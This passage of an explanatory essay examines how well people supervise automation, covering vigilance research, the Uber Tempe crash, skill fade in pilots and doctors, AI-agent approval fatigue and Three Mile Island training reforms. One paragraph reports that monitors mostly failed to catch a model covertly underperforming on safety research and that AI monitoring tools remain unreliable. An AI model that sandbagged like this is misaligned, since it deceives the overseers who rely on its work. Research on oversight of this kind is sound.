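But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Once they also had to steer and manage fuel, they seem to have moved their attention to the work that obviously needed it, which is sensible when a machine appears to be working. So the experiment supports the claim that people monitor automation poorly when they have other work to do, but not the stronger claim that they cannot monitor it at all. The weaker claim is almost as inconvenient for employers, because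 few of them will pay someone only to watch.

Participants in that study still saw many failures in two hours. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested a more realistic case, in which the automation failed only once in a session. Participants who had several tasks to do were less likely to notice the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early.

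### Targets that hardly ever appear

Airport screeners and radiologists have a similar problem. They can look at each image for as long as they like, but nearly all the images are harmless. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

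The fall is steeper in a mobile phone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. People playing on a phone have little reason to be careful, but the worst failures an operator has to catch are much rarer than one in a thousand.

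Missing rare targets can even be a reasonable policy. Imagine a screener who scores each bag for how suspicious it looks and wants to make as few errors as possible. Bags that contain weapons score, on average, three standard deviations higher than harmless bags, but the scores overlap, so the screener has to choose a cut-off. If half the bags contain a weapon, the best cut-off is midway between the two averages. If only one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, that cut-off would cause more than six false alarms for every weapon found. The screener then has to raise the cut-off to minimize errors, which means missing more of the weapons.

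| Illustrative screener | Misses when half the bags contain a weapon | Misses when 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| Averages three standard deviations apart | 7% | 51% |
| Averages four standard deviations apart | 2% | 20% |

Skill helps a great deal, but the more skilled screener in the second row still misses a larger share of rare weapons than the less skilled one misses of common weapons. Wolfe's participants also missed 7% of common targets, and they missed 30% of rare ones, so by this model they raised their cut-off less than the calculation would justify.

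The calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times worse, the best cut-off returns to the midpoint. An employer can therefore offset the effect of rare targets on the cut-off by reducing the penalty for false alarms, as the US Navy does when it lets any sailor stop flight operations without punishment. But the cut-off is only part of the problem, because eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

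### Are experts immune?

Most of these participants were not professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists in reading mammograms. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, in which half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal screening and 12% in the session.

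This is probably the best evidence that competence gives limited protection, because the readers were experts and the cancers were the same in both settings. But the settings differed in other ways. For example, false alarms in the special session had no consequences, because nobody had to call a healthy woman back for more tests.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both beginners and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. That is a strong claim, though it doesn't cover every kind of training someone might invent. Fisk and Schneider's result is compatible with it because their participants learned to spot a fixed target,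 whereas a complacent operator may not be looking at all.

Some studies weaken this view. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that the tendency to miss rare targets mostly disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Participants had got into a rhythm of answering "no" and often realised a moment too late that they had seen the target. An operator who can undo a mistake should therefore do better than one who can't. But hasty answers cannot fully explain the effect, because it also appears when people continuously watch a changing display, which is closer to an operator's job than pressing a button for each image. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of task in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*.

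*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes another experiment, in which three groups of radiologists read the same chest X-rays but were told different things about how common disease was. The experiment found no significant change in their performance. Perhaps being told that something is rare affects experts less than spending months without finding it.

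Remedies have been disappointing. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection of the rare targets. This remedy inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, hiding known test cases in the normal work did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieve. As recently as January 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* described the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn.

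### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

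| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
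| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian because Uber had not programmed it to recognize pedestrians away from crossings. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber had made the software wait one second before emergency braking, in case of a false alarm. If its limited braking, fully applied, could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software left emergency braking to the operator.

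An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had about one second. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds continuously on the same stretch of road without incident.

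### Three weeks of training and 73 laps

Uber had trained the operator for three weeks in a course that included classroom work, practice on a closed track and driving on public roads with a mentor. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test. On the track, motorised dummies stepped out like pedestrians, some of them away from crossings. Uber taught its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. This operator had since completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and had received a bonus for her performance in late 2017.

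The NTSB therefore ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors. It is hard to think of any lesson the course left out that would have saved Herzberg.

When the operator began training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. The company told investigators that this let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's competitor Cruise still used two people. A second person might have seen Herzberg, but would probably have helped more by making the operator uncomfortable about watching television.

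Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator. Managers rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked hers. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, the real number of violators was probably higher.

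The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also named Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. In the *McCain* collision, the board put the organisation first and the crew's mistakes second, so the order in which it lists causes is not a consistent guide to which explanation is right.

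### Was it complacency or misconduct?

An obvious objection is that the operator broke a rule she knew. Mackworth's participants failed while trying to watch the clock, whereas she had put on a programme before she left the garage. On this reading, bad conduct and poor supervision caused the Tempe crash, and the limits of human attention had little to do with it.

The NTSB nevertheless called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and added that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

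In the Tempe case, misconduct is hard to separate from complacency. At least 18 of the operator's colleagues had broken the same rule, and watching a machine that rarely fails is dull, which gives people a reason to look for something else to do. The operator chose her own distraction, whereas the researchers in the 1993 experiment assigned participants a competing task.

She could also take over quickly when she knew she had to. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had control of the car three seconds later. This suggests that the limits of attention matter most for failures that trigger no alert. Those limits explain much less about the Air France 447 and 737 MAX crashes, where the crews had plenty of alarms but struggled to make sense of them.

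### Let machines do the watching

If people are poor monitors, the natural remedy is to have machines do the monitoring and leave people with fewer, larger decisions, such as whether a system is fit to use and when to shut it down.

The Volvo in Tempe came from the factory with such a monitor. Its collision system could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but Uber set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With no response from the driver, automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash with a dummy on a test track, the car either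 stopped in time or slowed significantly.

An automatic monitor can be worth having even if it makes people less attentive. Suppose a person alone misses 30% of failures and the monitor misses 10%. If the person keeps watching as before and the two miss failures independently, together they miss 3%. If the person stops watching, only the monitor's 10% miss rate remains, still a third of the person's rate alone.

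### An interview with an Amazon engineer

In June 2026 the same argument was applied to the supervision of AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. A common safeguard is a human in the loop, who must approve an agent's actions before they take effect. Eric Brandwine, a vice president and engineer at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register that people who approve agents' actions again and again start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* presented his remarks as the company's position.

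Brandwine argues by analogy, according to The Next Web. A new nurse runs to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones the nurse slows down and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine had spoken about this kind of drift, known as the normalisation of deviance, at an Amazon conference in 2017. The idea fits the operator in Tempe, whose 26.5-second glance had no consequences the first time. But his argument is an experienced engineer's judgement, not a measurement of approval fatigue.

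His alternative is to limit what each agent may do, log its actions under its own identity, and hold the person who deployed it responsible. Amazon, which sells AI services, would profit if customers could run thousands of agents without waiting for approvals, as Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*. Yet Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers after incidents linked to AI-assisted changes to its software, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Whether those reviews count as a few large decisions or as more repetitive checking depends on how many changes each engineer has to read.

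### Who notices when the monitor fails?

Someone still has to notice when the monitor itself stops working, and its failures may be even rarer than those of the machine it monitors. If the monitor goes dead when it fails, regular testing is a good way to catch this, and nobody has to watch it between tests. A monitor that fails silently once in ten years on average and is tested every month will be out of action for about half a month per failure, or 0.4% of the time. With yearly tests, it will be out of action about 5% of the time.

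Testing helps much less when a monitor works as intended but its designers overlooked something. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash and would have passed a routine check. Only someone who thought to test it with a pedestrian away from a crossing would have found the gap. A monitor built by different people, with its own sensors, is less likely to have the same gap, which is why Volvo's brakes might have saved Herzberg when Uber's alert could not.

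Monitors for AI systems have not solved this problem. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, reported in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that its monitoring tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly failed to notice when a model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

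When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's collision system on and put a second person back in the car. A new camera sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The second person handled the tablet, so the first had only to watch the road and take over if needed. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detect failures well in similar conditions. But Uber let the person in the driver's seat watch for two hours before a compulsory break, about four times as long as Mackworth's participants took to start missing more of the double steps.

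## Do skills fade when the machine does the work?

A driver who watches an automated car attentively for two hours gets no practice at driving. This matters mainly if skills fade, because operators then slowly become unqualified, and nobody notices while the machine is doing the work. If skills last, a company can train its operators once and rely on their certificates.

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose manual skill and the knowledge they need for diagnosis, but she had no measurements of her own. Researchers have since tested pilots, doctors and programmers, and the results depend a good deal on which skill they measured.

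### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

In a study reported in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying at all for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become clearly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

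Airline pilots rarely stop for that long. They fly every month, but the automation does most of the flying, and it isn't obvious whether supervising it counts as practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. They flew some stretches with full automation, some by hand with the flight director's guidance, and some by hand from the basic instruments alone. The researchers counted an error whenever a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or drifted so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

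| Assignments missed | Full automation | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, on arrival | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude, on arrival | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Glide path, on approach | Not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Speed, on approach | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Speed, after abandoning the landing | Not tested | 6% | 38% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The paper's text swaps the two conditions, but its table is clear. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were "mostly intact". That seems fair for most of the flight, given that only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director. But it is generous for the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when the pilots missed more than a third of their assigned speeds.

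The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. They had all learned this thoroughly but no longer practised it. All but one could still tune a beacon, but seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three had already descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. The pilots tended to lose track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally tracks for them.

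The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the alerts that would have identified them:

| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their altitude |
| Skewed heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their heading |
| All speed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

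Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many still followed the faulty instrument. The third fault resembles the one on Air France 447. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, as the co-pilot on that flight should have done. Only five added thrust, and half of the 16 set off the warning four or more times before they sorted out the problem.

These pilots got no advice, because the second pilot in the cockpit was working for the researchers. A real crew would probably have done better. A more serious limitation is that nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. Casner and colleagues inferred that the skills had faded because the pilots remembered being well trained. That is plausible for navigation, but three of the 16 did not recall much early training in diagnosing puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have been good at it.

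### Two landings a month, or sixteen

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared pilots who land often with pilots who seldom do. A European airline chose 126 of its pilots at random, which avoids a weakness of the 747 experiment, where pilots volunteered and may have been unusually confident. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

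| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without an autopilot or flight director. The best predictor of precision was whether the pilot flew short-haul or long-haul. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or years since flight school.

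An earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, apparently part of the same sample. The captains had more than four times the flying hours, but their typical error was two and a half times as large sideways and more than twice as large vertically. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed outside the limits that pilots must meet to keep their licences. In groups this small, a gap that wide in failure rates would arise by chance about 7% of the time, but the difference in average precision is much too large to be due to chance.

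All nine of those pilots held valid licences and were flying passengers. They probably didn't know their skills had slipped. The same paper describes a 2008 study by Gillen in which pilots rated their own flying more highly than their simulator performance justified.

The gap may have causes other than lack of practice. The captains were on average 20 years older, and their last two simulator sessions had focused more on making decisions, while the first officers had practised flying by hand. The larger study deals with age and rank fairly well, because it includes captains who land often and first officers who don't. But it can't separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft, because every pilot who seldom landed flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, so the researchers thought the comparison reasonable.

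### Why the two results are compatible

Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots kept to an ideal path. A pilot can become half as precise and still make few errors that large. Together, the two results suggest that hand-flying becomes less precise with disuse but seldom collapses, at least in pilots who once learned it well.

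The roughness matters more when the margin for error is small. On a normal approach, it may lead to nothing worse than an untidy landing. It could start an accident at cruising altitude, where the Air France crew had about one degree between controlled flight and a stall warning.

Neither group of researchers followed the same pilots over time, and Haslbeck and Hoermann did not test diagnosis. The evidence that diagnosis suffers more than handling therefore comes from a 2014 study of 16 pilots and the 1971 experiment. Their results agree, but that is not much evidence on which to base an airline's training programme.

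### Polish doctors on days without AI

Researchers have studied the same question with AI in colonoscopy. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

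Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors in the later period missed adenomas in about one in 17 patients that they would previously have found. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

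Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma had fallen by 31%. But the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six in the first period.

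Other specialists doubted that AI had caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the researchers had not reported how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

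The Hospitalist reported that the researchers were surprised to find a larger drop at centres that started with higher detection rates. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because a centre that happens to have a good three months will usually have a lower rate in the next three, with or without AI.

Osmani also asked whether people with decades of experience could really lose a skill in three months, or had just changed their habits. The remedy depends on which happened. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the machine to mark a spot may only need to look harder on days without it, but a doctor who no longer recognises a flat adenoma needs retraining.

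### Norwegian doctors after the AI had gone

A Norwegian trial helps to tell the two apart. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

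| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were about 7% lower after using AI than before, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. This is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the 31% in Poland, as far as the two different measures can be compared.

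Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. A less comforting possibility is that the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with AI than without it, paid it little attention and so had no reason to lose skill.

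*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. But an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA cited the erosion of endoscopists' skills as already documented, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). That claim is too strong, because one study supports it and a larger one counts against it.

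### Programmers who never learned the library

The pilots and the experienced doctors had their skills before they started using the machine. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who had an AI assistant when they first tried a task. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

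The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, which is a slightly wider gap. The typical programmer with AI scored at about the 23rd percentile of the other group, although in a sample this small the true effect could be anything from slight to very large. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

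The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most to supervise an AI that writes it. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who had the AI do everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. But the participants chose these approaches themselves, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers.

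AI does not always get in the way of learning, either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. According to the summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to AI raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to students who had asked for explanations. That paper also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

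Shen and Tamkin's participants had about an hour and were told to work as fast as they could, and none had a job that depended on knowing Trio. People under those conditions are likely to take shortcuts. Shen and Tamkin expect that AI agents, which need even less involvement from the user, would harm learning more, but they didn't test any.

### Losing a skill and never having it

Someone who has lost a skill and someone who never learned it can get the same score on a test, so researchers have to measure the same person before and after to show a loss. The Norwegian trial did this, and the Polish study came close by comparing the same group of doctors. Shen and Tamkin's participants had never known the library, so their study did not measure skill loss.

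The remedies also differ. An operator whose skill has lapsed needs refresher sessions and may relearn quickly, while one who never had the skill needs the original course, perhaps with the machine switched off. If a company gives both the same half-day refresher, much of it will be wasted on the operator who never had the skill.

The difference also limits how far the reassuring results apply. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings on hand-flying assume that pilots mastered it early, and might not hold if airlines cut back that early training. Friedrich (2021), in *The influence of training level*, cites a concern from 1995 that pilots who start on highly automated aircraft may never develop much manual skill. So today's veterans could keep their skills through decades of automation while their successors never acquire them, and tests of the veterans would not reveal this.

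### How fast, and how much practice?

Evidence from pilots suggests that people first lose the ability to keep track of a situation, recall what comes next and diagnose a fault. Four months without flying is enough to damage these skills, and years of flying with a computer handling these tasks apparently damages them too. Well-learned manual control of the aircraft lasts longer, though it becomes less precise.

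Nobody has a reliable curve for how fast skills fade. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, assumes that skill decays exponentially and that cognitive skills fall by 30% in four months without practice. On those assumptions, a pilot drops below 80% of full skill after about eleven weeks. But Leonidov credits the 30% to Casner and colleagues, who measured no such decline. The nearest figure in their paper is for mind-wandering, which was associated with about 30% of the variation in pilots' navigation errors. If the true decline were 10% in four months, an equally unsupported number, the pilot would stay above 80% for more than eight months, and an airline using that number would arrive at a very different training interval.

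The evidence on practice is just as thin. All the pilots in the 2014 comparison had four simulator sessions a year. Among those who also made about 16 landings a month, 28 of 30 stayed within the licensing limits, compared with 20 of 27 among those who made three or four. So quarterly simulator sessions don't fully replace regular hand-flying. Yet according to Leonidov, current rules don't require pilots to practise flying by hand more often than their annual checks.

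It isn't clear that more sessions would even help with diagnosis. In the 747 experiment, seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training, which pilots repeat at fixed intervals, at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings. They handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could practise more cheaply by following the computer's work closely and continually predicting its next step. Pilots whose minds wandered less made fewer navigation errors, but that could be because poor navigators find it harder to keep their minds on the route.

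### A trial for people who supervise AI

To settle the question for people who supervise AI, researchers would first have to test competent people without AI. They would then randomly assign each person an amount of unaided work, such as none, one day a month or one day a week, and repeat the test over at least a year. The test should cover finding errors, diagnosing faults and doing some work from scratch, because the pilots' results suggest that these abilities fade at different rates. A parallel group of beginners would show how much unaided work people need to learn the skill.

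Such a trial would need roughly fifty people in each group to detect a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of planted errors that supervisors catch. This estimate assumes 20 errors per person and allows for some people being consistently better than others.

Keeping people away from the AI would be harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The Polish centres' arrangement was better because the system switched off automatically on the chosen days and the doctors had no say in it.

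## Can training prepare people for a failure nobody rehearsed?

Regular practice can keep a skill from fading, but only if a company knows which skill its operators will need, and nobody can rehearse every failure. The training view therefore depends on transfer, the psychologists' term for applying what was learned in one situation to a different one. People who blame design doubt that a company should count on transfer. Perrow thought the worst accidents would come from combinations of faults too unfamiliar for any earlier lesson to apply.

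A few dozen well-chosen exercises could prepare a crew for thousands of failures if the lessons transfer well to new situations, but if they transfer poorly, each exercise covers little more than the failure it contains. A lesson that suits one emergency can also lead people to do the wrong thing in another (negative transfer), as happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The American nuclear industry then spent more than a decade rebuilding its training.

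### A rising water level

The reactor at Three Mile Island kept its cooling water under high pressure so that it would not boil. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, held the pressure steady. Operators also used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system contained. If the tank filled with water, they would lose the steam cushion and could no longer control the pressure, so they had learned in training to avoid this.

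On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer stuck open. Coolant escaped, the pressure fell, and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing coolant. The emergency pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators saw the high level, concluded there was too much water and cut the emergency flow to a trickle. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History*, they took no action to cool the core for several hours, and by the time they flooded it the damage was beyond repair.

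Mike Derivan, a shift supervisor at another plant, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the Three Mile Island operators followed their training. Operators who had learned the same course more thoroughly might have cut the flow even sooner.

President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". It called the operators' training "greatly deficient", held both the plant's owner and the NRC responsible, and described the NRC's training standards as "shallow". It found that even the senior operators did not understand the reactor deeply enough to deal with such a confusing situation. But the commission somewhat understated the equipment's faults. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* notes that the control-room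 instruments wrongly indicated that the valve was closed, which would have made the leak hard for operators to find, whatever their training.

Forrest Remick of Penn State University, who had been an operator, a trainer and an examiner, had complained about the training four years earlier. He thought courses aimed too much at passing exams and too little at understanding reactors. Trainees often got through them by rote. An operator who has memorised the rule about the pressurizer level can apply it perfectly, but needs to know why the rule exists to notice when it no longer holds.

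### The same valve, eighteen months earlier

On 24 September 1977 Derivan was in charge at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio when it had almost the same failure. According to the NRC's record, the steam generators lost part of their water supply, the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, and the pressurizer level rose to its maximum. After about 25 minutes an operator realised that the relief valve had stuck, and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only about a tenth of full power, so the crew had more time than the Three Mile Island crew would have.

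Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors. Bert Dunn, who managed its analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a memo on 9 February 1978 titled *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*. He described his "serious concern" that operators might stop the emergency pumps too early after a leak, and explained that the pumps had to keep running at full flow until they could make up for the heat the reactor was producing. The company still had not sent its customers new instructions when the valve at Three Mile Island stuck thirteen months later.

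The manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor had an employee who had described in detail the failure that the operators never rehearsed. A one-hour lesson on Davis-Besse might have been enough, without the operators having to apply their training to an unfamiliar problem. The French appeal judges later found much the same fault with Airbus, which had been slow to tell airlines what it knew about probes icing up. Three Mile Island is good evidence that narrow training can mislead people, but we can't learn much from it about failures that are unforeseeable.

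### Rebuilding the training

Three weeks after the accident, the NRC began reviewing how operators qualified. It soon accepted most of its staff's sixteen recommendations. The pass mark in the written exam rose from 70% to 80%, and candidates also had to score at least 70% in every part. By 1982 each shift needed two senior operators instead of one, plus a technical adviser. The adviser had to have a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, and special training in accidents. This requirement is relevant to the earlier calculation about a second operator, because someone with a different education is less likely to share the crew's blind spots.

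The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO inspected plants, accredited their training programmes and told them about failures at other plants. Sharing this news addressed the weakness that had kept Dunn's warning inside his own company.

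American utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988. The number of training staff grew eightfold in a decade while the number of reactors grew by two-thirds, so each reactor had almost five times as many trainers. The NRC issued new requirements for the simulators in April 1981. Its staff at first wanted a simulator for every plant, because one modelled on a different plant can teach the wrong layout and timing. They later decided that some plants could share, and the final rule of 1987 did not require every utility to obtain a simulator modelled on its own plant. Two commissioners thought the rule too lax.

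Engineers also rewrote the emergency procedures. Under the old ones, a crew had to decide which accident they were having before they could look up the response, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong response. The new ones, which the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants* dates to the 1980s, start from symptoms. The crew check a few vital conditions, such as whether the core is getting enough cooling, and restore any that are out of range, even if they don't yet know what caused the problem.

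This is probably the cleverest reform for unrehearsed failures. Thousands of faults can cut off cooling to a core, but a crew can practise the handful of ways to restore it. The reform is as much a change of design as of training, because it replaces a task that people do badly with one they do better. But it assumes that the instruments measuring those few conditions are accurate.

Two of the NRC's commissioners wanted senior operators to have a bachelor's degree, but a panel of personnel experts from other government agencies advised against it in 1982. One reason was that the panel had found no evidence from similar jobs, with long watches and high stress, that graduates necessarily did better. A degree evidently doesn't guarantee that an operator understands a particular reactor well enough to question a gauge. The NRC settled for encouraging operators to study.

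The reforms were slow and contested. INPO's retiring president told the NRC in 1984 that binding rules on training would "end the march to excellence". The NRC gave way and issued a policy statement instead. In 1990 a court ruled that Congress had required binding rules, and the NRC issued them in 1993. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training* calls the process bumpy and slow but credits it with real improvements in safety. This praise is more credible because the organisation often criticises the industry.

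### Asleep at Peach Bottom

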